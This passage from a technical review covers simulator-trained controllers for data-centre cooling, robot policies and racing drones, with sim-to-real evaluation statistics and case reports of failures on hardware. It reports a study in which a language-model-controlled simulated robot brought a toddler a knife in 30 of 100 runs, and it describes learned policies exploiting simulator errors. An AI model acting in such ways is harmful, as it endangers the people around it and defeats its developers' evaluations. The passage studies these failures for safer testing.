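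The highest figure, 21%, comes from comparing one day in November with PID control in May, so seasonal changes in the supply water may have contributed. A better comparison used two weeks of the policy in June and the following two weeks of PID control. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, although it controlled only four units. In a small test room with 22 servers, two other learning methods used less energy but let the air get too warm, so energy savings alone would have been a poor way to choose among the methods.

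Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a cooling policy trained in a simulator, a physical model built from each building's geometry, materials and equipment. Starting from recorded conditions, Meta tests many airflow setpoints in the simulator and trains the policy to choose those that scored best. Since 2021, the policy has set the airflow in one pilot region, where it has reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Because fan power varies with the cube of airflow, a 20% saving in fan energy needs only about 7% less airflow.

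The pilot is evidence that a simulator-trained policy can run a large cooling system for years. The size of the saving is harder to assess, because Meta doesn't report the hours of operation or the method of comparison. Its graphs show the policy's setpoint beside the one that the old rules would have produced.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) trained a policy in a simulation of a real home, then ran it in that home without further training. Heat from sunlight was one of the main differences between the simulation and the home.

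### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, a policy receives live measurements and computes commands, but the existing controller keeps running the plant. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for chilled-water valves that has run this way since September 2026 on 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel. The policy has not yet controlled any of the valves, so it has not saved any energy.

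The trial has still been useful, because the researchers found two problems without making any guest uncomfortable. The policy's valve commands jumped between fully open and fully closed on a type of unit missing from its training. Fans were also off in 23% of the readings from fan-coil units, whereas the training records had shown them always on.

Shadow mode cannot show how the policy's commands would affect the building, because the existing controller determines each new temperature. If the policy's commands would slowly overheat a room, shadow mode does not test how the policy would respond to the overheated room. Ali and colleagues therefore treat shadow mode as a test of whether a policy is fit to take control, and plan an active trial with alternating days before claiming any savings.

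### Measuring the savings

A building runs one control system at a time, and there is no identical building with the same weather and occupants to compare it with. Every reported saving therefore depends on an estimate of how much energy the building would have used otherwise. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reduced one source of variation by testing both methods in the same occupied house, but weather and occupants still change over time.

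Alternating controllers from day to day works well if the effects of the previous controller fade quickly. Otherwise, engineers can fit a model of daily energy use to data from before the trial, then estimate the saving as the model's prediction minus the measured use. Ali and colleagues built such a model for a second hotel. Over a 46-day test period, its predicted total was within 0.07% of the measured use. In another period, it was off by nearly 8% after the hotel's energy use had changed for reasons unrelated to learned control. An error of that size could hide most of a 10% saving or make a saving appear where there was none.

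Even a model without such a bias needs time. ASHRAE, the American society that writes standards for heating and cooling, publishes a formula for the uncertainty of a measured saving. With the daily error of the hotel model (8.6%) and a strong correlation between successive days, it becomes approximately

$$\frac{\text{uncertainty}}{\text{saving}} \approx \frac{0.26\,t}{F\sqrt{m}},$$

where $F$ is the saving as a fraction of energy use, $m$ is the number of days, and $t$ is about 1 for 68% confidence and 2 for 95%. Engineers would know a 10% saving to within half its size after about four weeks at 68% confidence, and a 5% saving after about four months. At 95% confidence, the times are four times as long, or about 15 weeks and 14 months.

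A weak baseline can also inflate a saving. In Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, some PID-controlled fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods, so better conventional control might have captured part of the gain. The reported percentages also refer to different things:

| Trial | Learned from | Time in control | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Plant data | 9 months | The sites' own history | 12%, later about 30%, of energy per unit of cooling |
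| Google server floor | 3 hours of random commands | About a day per setting | A week of PID control | 6 to 9% of floor cooling cost |
| University chiller plant | Plant data, including its own | Alternate days for 3 months | Tuned rules | 9% of plant energy |
| Commercial building | Plant data, including its own | Alternate days for 3 months | Tuned rules | 13% of plant energy |
| Server rooms in China | Plant data | Over 2,000 hours | PID control on other dates | 14 to 21% of air-side energy |
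| Meta pilot region | Simulator | Since 2021 | Method not stated | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water |
| Hotel valves | Simulator built from plant data | None (shadow mode) | – | None measured |

### Learning from records or from a simulator

Plant records capture the real physics, but only for the commands the plant received. Lazic and colleagues compared a controller based on three hours of random commands with one based on a week of PID records, which was 56 times as much data. The first controller cost about 7% less to run under comparable conditions. The PID loops had kept the floor so steady that their records contained little information about how the equipment behaved outside that narrow range.

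A program that relies on records can also get cause and effect wrong. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator that looked up similar moments in the hotel's records. The existing controller opens a valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together. On some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the real data. The researchers corrected the simulator with physical rules and later abandoned it.

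Their replacement learns each night from recorded operation, without a simulator. In a replay of 60 days, the first version's valve commands drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's. The researchers then penalised departures from the commands of the policy already in place, which keeps the learner close to that policy but slows any improvement.

With a physical simulator, designers can try commands that no operator has given. Meta also values it for conditions missing from the records and for new data centres, which have no records yet. However, detailed models take a lot of work to build. Luo and colleagues consider them hard to justify for many older buildings, and Zhan and colleagues expect large errors even after careful calibration. Simpler simulators may help. Goldfeder and Sipple fitted one to a two-storey building and reported a temperature drift of just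 over half a degree in six hours (*A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, 2023).

None of these trials compared the two approaches on the same building. The savings from learning from records are better documented, but that approach worked best when the program could also experiment on the plant. Small experiments are harmless in a chiller plant, but operators would forbid them near the operating limits of a hazardous plant.

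### Controllers that have not left the simulator

Most studies of learned building control do not test the controller in a real building. *Reinforcement learning for building controls*, a 2020 review, found that 11% of studies had done so. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, a review of studies since 2019, puts the share at 23%. Both figures measure how many studies ran a field trial, not how many trials succeeded, and researchers may be less likely to publish a trial that failed.

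Much of the simulated work uses shared benchmarks such as BOPTEST and Sinergym, in which every controller can face the same simulated building and weather. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark based on a detailed model of the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It compares conventional rules with learned controllers that adjust the cooling towers, pumps and valves. Such comparisons avoid differences in weather, but a policy trained in the benchmark can exploit errors in its model, which rules written for real equipment cannot do. A better score in the benchmark is therefore a reason to try a policy on Frontier, but it doesn't show how much the policy would save there.

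Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that a controller saves energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to energy actually saved.

Field evidence is also uneven. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers and called for better experimental protocols and more attention to costs and labour. *Building2Building* (2026) cites their review as evidence that savings are inconsistent, and adds that policies rarely transfer from one building to another. It proposes training across many simulated buildings, much as domain randomization trains across many simulated robots. *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization*, a review of work in real buildings, reports that long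 trials are scarce too.

### Slow plants and fast ones

Long field trials expose problems that a ten-trial robot experiment would probably miss. At Luo and colleagues' sites, temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient until the next cleaning. During the trial, engineers also changed the software that carried out BCOOLER's commands. A hazardous plant would have similar problems, so these findings are relevant to it even though the physics differs.

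The successes carry over less well to faster systems, because cooling systems give people time to react. In a room with a time constant of 10 hours, a wrong heating command held for five minutes moves the temperature less than 1% of the way to its new steady value. In the same five minutes, the TCV tokamak's controller would issue three million commands. An operator who dislikes BCOOLER's choices can switch back to the old rules to correct the problem, but nobody could react in time to do that for a plasma whose displacement doubles every half millisecond.

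Cooling systems also tolerate small mistakes. Luo and colleagues' facilities permitted slight violations of some limits, and the old control rules violated some of them too. A controller with the same record would be unacceptable where one violation could crack a vessel. BCOOLER also saved less on hot days with heavy loads, when the machines ran close to capacity and it had few choices. These conditions are the closest to an emergency, and a trial designed to measure average savings includes few of them.

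## Paired tests: do simulator scores predict results on hardware?

The building trials mostly measured how much a controller saved, not how well a simulator predicted those savings. In a *paired test*, engineers run the same policies in a simulator and on hardware, under conditions matched as closely as possible, and compare the scores. Most of these tests use robots, because a robot can repeat a task hundreds of times and its failures have minor consequences.

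### Scores, rankings and failures

Engineers may want to know whether a policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts will also succeed in 80% of real ones, which depends on that policy's performance gap. Often they only want to know which of several policies is best, and then every simulated score can be 20 points too high as long as the policies are in the right order.

On a hazardous plant, it matters most whether the controller fails in simulation under the same conditions as on the plant. A simulator could match a real failure rate of 10% exactly and still predict the wrong failures, for example if the simulated arm drops heavy objects and the real arm drops slippery ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly distinguishes success prediction, ranking and risk profile, but its central measure is a correlation between simulated and real success rates. Most other paired tests also report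 mainly correlations.

### Correlation and misranked policies

Let $s_i$ be the simulated score of policy $i$ and $h_i$ its score on hardware, with averages $\bar s$ and $\bar h$. The *Pearson correlation* is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 if the points $(s_i, h_i)$ lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. It doesn't measure whether simulation and hardware scores are equal. If every policy succeeds half as often on hardware as in simulation, $r$ is still 1.

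*Spearman's rank correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. It treats every swap of neighbouring ranks alike, whether the two policies differ by 1 point or by 40. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, they look at all the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, take the largest difference in real score, and average these over the $N$ policies:

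$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|h_i-h_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(h_i<h_j)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking gives an MMRV of 0. An invented example shows how the measures can disagree:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 80% |
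| D | 85% | 70% |
| E | 90% | 60% |

The Pearson correlation across all five policies is 0.96, which most papers would call strong, but it is that high because of A and B, which are so bad that almost any simulator would give them low scores. Among C, D and E, the only policies anyone would consider using, the correlation is −1. E has the highest simulated score but fails on hardware twice as often as C. Across all five policies, the rank correlation is only 0.6 and the MMRV is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

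If all the policies are about equally good, the correlation can be low even if the simulator is accurate. A success rate near 50%, measured over 20 hardware attempts, has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so those attempts cannot reliably show which of two policies is better when they differ by 5 points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies perform similarly.

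Pooling tasks can also inflate the correlation. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from people, computes its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. If one task is easy both in simulation and on hardware, and another is hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulator scores don't distinguish between methods. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV, which compares methods only within the same task.

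### Navigation and the sliding exploit

In an early paired test, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) examined whether the winner of a simulated robot competition would also win on a real robot. They trained nine navigation policies in the simulator Habitat, scanned a laboratory room with a 3D camera and imported the scan into Habitat. They then ran each policy in the real room and the simulated one, from the same starting points to the same goals. With three layouts of cardboard obstacles, five routes per layout and three attempts per route, this made 405 simulated runs and 405 real ones, which took about 40 hours.

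With the settings of the 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation was 0.603 for a second score that also accounts for route length, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order on that score.

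Much of the trouble came from one simplification: the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. They kept the setting with the highest correlation, which was sliding off and no noise. This raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the misordered pairs from nine to five.

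Kadian and colleagues chose these settings using the same nine policies on which they report the improvement, so a new set of policies would probably show a smaller one. Even ignoring this selection effect, a correlation of 0.844 from nine policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.97. The best setting also had no movement noise, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. They take this as a sign that their noise model may have been wrong. But switching off sliding corrected a known physical error, so that part of the improvement is more likely to carry over to other policies.

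### SIMPLER and robot arms

Li and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from real robots to simulation. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes, to cheaply evaluate policies trained on recordings of real robot arms. They fitted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to recordings, pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

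The full study covered two kinds of robot and about 1,500 runs. On one kind, the researchers compared six policies on three tasks: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The Pearson correlation between simulator and hardware scores averaged 0.924, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. An easier method that developers often use, measuring how well a policy predicts the commands in held-out recordings, had a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

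The six policies included one saved at the start of training and another saved after 15% of it. These two widen the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, as A and B do in the invented example. The low MMRV is better evidence, because it means the simulator rarely ranked two policies in the wrong order when their results on the robot differed much.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the simulator reproduced particular weaknesses. They changed the background, lighting, table surface and camera position, and added distracting objects. New patterned table surfaces lowered success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while new plain colours lowered it by 4% and 2%. In simulation, one policy, Octo-Base, had also been unusually sensitive to the colours of the robot's arm. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again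 fell more than another policy's. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they found the weakness in simulation before they looked for it on the robot. But these tests concern what the camera sees, so they provide little evidence about failures caused by forces or delays.

*AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system that runs robot trials without human supervision, reports that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy. When moving an eggplant into a sink, one policy did very poorly in simulation but often succeeded on the real robot. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore still be badly wrong about the policy an engineer wants to use.

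For simulator scores to predict results on hardware, the simulated scenes must also resemble the real task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared policies built on different vision networks. Their real performance had a correlation of −0.475 with their scores on a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 with their scores in simulations of the real experiments.

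### Reconstructed scenes

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, but many newer robots have a camera on the wrist, which moves with the arm. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the whole scene in three dimensions. A person films the real scene for a few minutes, and a program turns the video into a simulated scene that looks realistic from any angle. A conventional physics engine calculates the motion. Each new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

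The researchers built simulated copies of six real scenes and tested four published policies (the training settings also list a second version of one). In each scene, they ran each policy 20 times on hardware and 50 times in simulation, and scored each run by how much of the task the policy completed. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across scenes, with a low of 0.81. Before the simulated runs, each policy needed a little extra training on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated demonstrations. The simulated demonstrations came from other scenes, so they mainly adapted the policy to the simulator's appearance. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies.

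Jain and colleagues then tested whether the mismatch came from the images or the physics. When they gave one policy real camera images but made the arm follow the simulated motion, its performance did not fall. When they gave it simulated images with the real arm's motion, performance fell by about 25%. So for slow movements of rigid objects, the images mattered more than the physics. The physics mattered more in the Minitaur and ANYmal experiments, where walking robots fell when the simulator modeled their motors inaccurately. Realistic images would not help a tokamak's magnetic controller either, because it reads magnetic sensors rather than camera images.

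### Comparing policies across laboratories

Hardware results can also be a poor guide if they come from too few tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm at seven universities. In each of 612 comparisons, an evaluator chose the scene and task, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference and a progress score. To obtain a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

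The standard way to turn pairwise preferences into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that A beats B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

A program then finds the abilities that best fit the recorded preferences. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of the task, because two policies look equally good on a task that is trivial for both. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy agreed much less well with the reference. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, because the reference comes from the same tasks and partly from the same runs. Still, the result is a reason for caution about paired tests in general, since many use fewer tasks than this conventional test did.

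Researchers have since used *RoboArena*'s hardware results to check simulators. Jain and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their simulated scores and *RoboArena*'s real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with results on 752 real picking tasks, but it has fewer real runs and wider error bars for opening and closing tasks. The simulated and real scenes in these comparisons do not match one to one. The scores still agree, which suggests that the policies differ a lot in general ability and are therefore easy to rank. Jain and colleagues also point out that the real tests include soft objects and complex contacts that their simulator does not cover.

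### Video models as simulators

Some researchers replace the physics engine with a neural network trained on videos of robots, so they don't have to build the scene or write down its physics. The network takes the current image and the policy's command and generates the next images. The policy responds to those, and the loop continues until a person or another model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

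Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that a world model preserved the relative ranking of policies. It reproduced the arm's movements well but had trouble reproducing how objects respond when touched. Jain and colleagues found a similar problem with Ctrl-World, an open video model. It often generated false outcomes when the gripper touched an object, and its MMRV was 0.22.

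More recent models do better. *RoboWorld* (2026) replayed *RoboArena* tests of eight policies in a video model, using 100 GPU-hours, and obtained a ranking close to the real one. The correlation improved with more trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, with 20 starting positions each, although the simulated scores were slightly too high. Those positions came from the model's training conditions, so the test doesn't show how the model behaves in unfamiliar ones.

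### Scores without a hardware counterpart

Some reported correlations don't involve hardware. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 between policy scores in its video model and in another simulator. The policies were versions saved during a single training run, so they presumably ranged from barely trained to fully trained, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

Other benchmarks report only simulator scores. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported how well general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised five times per task and was then tested on ten new scenes. The company had previewed tests on physical arms a month earlier, but those were different robots, so there are no hardware results to compare with the simulated scores. The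 scores compare the models in this simulator but do not estimate how often a real G1 would succeed.

Simulated failures can still be useful warnings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to provoke mistakes. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, although the models nearly always behaved well when the same situations were described in text. The researchers state that these rates do not reflect the real world, but a developer who sees this failure in simulation has good reason to look for it before running the model on a real robot.

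### Correcting simulated scores with a few real runs

Engineers who have a biased simulator and a small budget for hardware can combine the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use many simulated runs to estimate the success rate and a few pairs to estimate the simulator's error. Let $f_j$ be the outcomes of $N$ simulated runs (1 for success, 0 for failure). In $n$ separate pairs, let $f_i$ be the simulated outcome and $y_i$ the real one. The corrected estimate is

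$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i).$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs, and that 50 separate pairs turn out as follows:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator succeeds** | 30 | 9 |
| **Simulator fails** | 1 | 10 |

The controller succeeds in simulation in 39 pairs (78%) and on the robot in 31 (62%), so the simulated success rate is 16 points too high. Subtracting this gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

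The uncertainty comes from both terms. The difference $y_i-f_i$ is −1 in nine pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the other forty, which gives it a variance of $10/50-0.16^2=0.174$. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}+\frac{0.174}{50}}\approx 0.060,$$

or 6.0 points. The 50 robot runs alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 6.9 points. Reaching 6.0 points without the simulator would take about 65 robot runs, so the 1,000 simulated runs were worth about 15 real ones. An unlimited number would be worth only two or three more, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

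The benefit depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree. If the totals stayed the same but they disagreed in 14 pairs instead of 10, the standard error would be 7.2 points, and it would be better to ignore the simulator. Badithela and colleagues observed the same pattern on a real arm that handled about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs, their method saved over 25% of the robot trials when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, over 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was about −0.05. Their confidence intervals are valid for small samples, unlike the simple standard error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction with reconstructed scenes.

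These correlations compare individual objects or starting positions under one policy. Strong correlations are harder to achieve here than between the average scores of different policies. Badithela and colleagues averaged many simulated runs for each real condition because a single attempt is extremely hard to predict. Repeated attempts from the same starting position can end differently on the real robot.

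The corrected average also gives little information about where failures occur. In the example, the robot failed in 19 pairs, and the simulator failed in only 10 of those. An engineer who used the simulator to find the robot's failures would have missed nearly half of them. The correction is also valid only for the conditions the pairs came from, so pairs recorded in normal operation cannot correct a simulator's predictions for an emergency.

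### Few policies, and policies trained in the simulator

Paired tests usually involve many runs but few policies, and having few policies makes the correlation between simulator and hardware scores uncertain. A simulator that ranked four policies at random would match their hardware ranking one time in 24. With five policies, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99, and with four, the interval includes negative values.

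Adding clearly bad policies raises the correlation, but no operator would run a bad policy on a hazardous plant such as a tokamak just to obtain another data point. The operator can compare only policies that seem good enough to try, and these may be so similar that their order on hardware is mostly chance. For such a plant, pairing individual runs of one good policy, as Badithela and colleagues do, is therefore more practical than correlating many policies.

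A more serious difficulty is that the high correlations in SIMPLER, *PolaRiS* and *RoboArena* may not apply to controllers trained by trial and error in the simulator. Such controllers have had millions of opportunities to exploit the simulator's errors, while the policies in those studies learned mainly from real robots and had few. In Habitat, where the policies did learn in the simulator, most scored nearly perfectly there but varied widely on the robot. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that after training on LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, nearly all their policies scored 90 to 95% there but ranged from poor to good on real robots. Too much extra training in their own simulator also lowered its correlation with hardware. On TCV, the policy with the best simulated tracking did worse than its predecessor.

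*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, also cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator. Atreya and colleagues expect that even hardware rankings could lose their value once developers optimize for them.

A team can reduce the problem by training in one simulator and testing in another that shares as little of its code and data as possible. But if the team keeps choosing policies by their test scores, it will gradually select policies that benefit from the second simulator's errors too. It then needs to run the latest policies both in that simulator and on hardware, because agreement measured with earlier policies no longer shows how well the simulator predicts hardware results.

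## Case reports: how simulator-trained controllers have failed on hardware

Researchers who run paired tests count failures on hardware but seldom trace each one to its cause. A case report traces one failure to its cause. To be useful evidence about simulators, it has to identify the machine, what the simulator left out or got wrong, what happened, and how the researchers found the cause. The best-documented cases involve small robots and racing drones. These failures have five kinds of causes, and some have more than one: simulator errors that the policy exploited, sensor errors, situations missing from training, physics missing from the simulator, and motor limits.

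### Exploited simulator errors

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes two early cases. The researchers used artificial evolution, rather than reinforcement learning, to produce neural network controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. In this method, a program scores a population of networks in simulation and breeds new ones from the better performers. They evolved controllers with no simulated noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that noise. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

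| Simulated noise | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each mark is a subjective average over five controllers, so small differences mean little. But Jakobi and colleagues also explain two of the failures by how the networks worked.

One controller, evolved in a simulation without noise, avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees. There, it circled the arena forever and scored well. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it hit objects because its network could not detect them on one side.

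Another controller, evolved with double noise, steered towards a lamp using one sensor on each side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to drive the wheels forward. In simulation, noise often pushed both readings high enough for the robot to advance. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered on the spot, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into a wall.

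A controller can come to depend on simulated noise, so adding more than the real machine has is not always the cautious choice. If the program had drawn the noise level at random from a range that included the real machine's level, this controller would have scored badly in the quieter episodes.

Another response is to predict which solutions will transfer. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe experiments with a four-legged robot in which the gaits that scored best in simulation transferred badly. Their *transferability approach* estimates how far the simulator can be trusted for each candidate solution, so that the search can avoid solutions that depend on the simulator's errors. These estimates have to come from trials on the robot, including trials of some gaits that transfer badly.

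### Sensor errors

In April 2025, the MonoRace control system won a drone-racing competition in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and three human champions. Its policy was trained in a simulator and set the motor commands 500 times a second while the drone flew at up to 100 km/h. The policy was designed for exact values of the drone's position and motion, but in flight it receives estimates based on one camera and motion sensors.

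Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, traced two crashes to the accelerometer, which could measure at most 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Hard thrust and vibration together exceeded this limit, so the readings became badly wrong and the drone's estimate of its own position diverged. The researchers replayed the recordings through a modified estimator that switched to a physical model of the drone whenever the accelerometer disagreed too much with that model. The replay correctly showed the drone heading into a gate, and the gate positions it implied matched the camera images.

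The policy crashed in two of four flights without this modification and in none of three with it. Even if the modification made no difference, there would be a 29% chance of both crashes falling among the unmodified flights, so the replay is much stronger evidence of the cause than the flight record.

The camera caused two more crashes. Its long cables bent under high thrust and touched other electronics, and the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. In one flight, the camera failed completely. In another, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed one gate before it hit the next.

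Both sensor faults got worse when the drone accelerated hard, so the policy's own commands degraded the information it received. If simulated noise doesn't depend on the commands, training gives the policy no reason to fly more gently.

Simulators also tend to add noise to each sensor independently. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of real sensors err together, and that simulating these shared errors improved transfer. This matters because a policy can learn to average its sensors. Averaging eight sensors typically reduces independent errors to about 35% of a single sensor's error, but it does not reduce an error that all eight share.

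Errors can also persist over time. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone system that estimates its position partly from camera images. At high speed the images blur, and the estimate drifts. The researchers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, fitted models of the drift and the accelerations their simulator had missed, and trained the policy further with both models.

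Kaufmann and colleagues then compared methods in simulation. With realistic air forces or realistic estimation errors, a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization could not finish a lap, while Swift completed the track. They acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flight data. When they gave the other methods the same model of the estimation errors, those methods improved but still did not finish reliably.

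Later racing systems changed which measurements the drone relies on. The policy in *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) does not use the accelerometer, because it saturates. During flight, the policy also estimates the camera's angle, which shifts in knocks and crashes, and the maximum motor speed, which falls as the battery drains. Swift had needed a motion-capture system at the track to measure its errors. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that needs no such measurements and was still competitive with a champion pilot.

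### Situations missing from training

Swift lost ten of its 25 races against three human champions. It collided with the opponent in four of those losses, hit a gate in four and was slower in two. Swift could not perceive its opponent, so it did nothing to avoid a collision. Kaufmann and colleagues do not give causes for the individual gate collisions, so those collisions are weak evidence about any particular simulator error.

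MonoRace was also trained on a simulated empty track. In a race between four autonomous drones, it took off first, caught up with the slower drones and flew into one of them. More accurate simulated physics would not have prevented the collision, because the controller would still have had no training with other drones.

Swift was also not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often keep racing if their drone still flies. Its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

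Adding opponents to the simulator would introduce new errors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent people as agents with predefined movements and basic reactions, and that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about their behaviour. For example, a drone might learn to force its way past a simulated pilot who always yields.

### Missing physics

*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes a robot trained in simulation to swing a ball on a string into a cup. On hardware, the string sometimes wrapped around the arm. The simulated string passed straight through the arm, so training never included a tangled string. The muscle model was accurate enough for a separate reaching task, in which the best policy ended within about 1 degree of its target. The researchers suggest that a better string model could let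 the policy learn to recover from tangles.

Researchers can be more certain of a cause when they create the fault themselves. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) attached a spring to one leg of a four-legged Unitree Go2 but left it out of the simulation. In four-second trials, the original policy finished as much as about 2 metres off target, and it failed outright when told to walk sideways in one direction. Dao and Fern then recorded just over four minutes of walking, trained a small network to add the missing torque to the simulated joint, and retrained the policy. The largest error fell to about half a metre.

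In a simulated version of this experiment, Dao and Fern also tried to account for the spring by fitting only the joint's friction and motor inertia. Policies retrained this way did far worse than the original policy, because no value of either parameter can reproduce the effect of a spring.

Wider randomization can fail for the same reason. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies on a simulated humanoid with flexible joints, which were absent from training. When commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second, the policy trained with randomized parameters made no progress. One trained with random forces reached 0.06 metres per second, and one trained with torque disturbances from a neural network reached 0.36, still less than half the commanded speed.

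The simulators also lacked the screw hole that caught the block in OpenAI's robot hand and the beam heating that moved the plasma boundary on DIII-D.

### Motor limits

An electric motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply as it spins, so it can deliver less torque at high speed. Voltage, current and heat also limit how quickly the torque can change, as *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* notes. Many simulators apply only a fixed torque limit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, replaced it with one that depends on the joint speed $v$:

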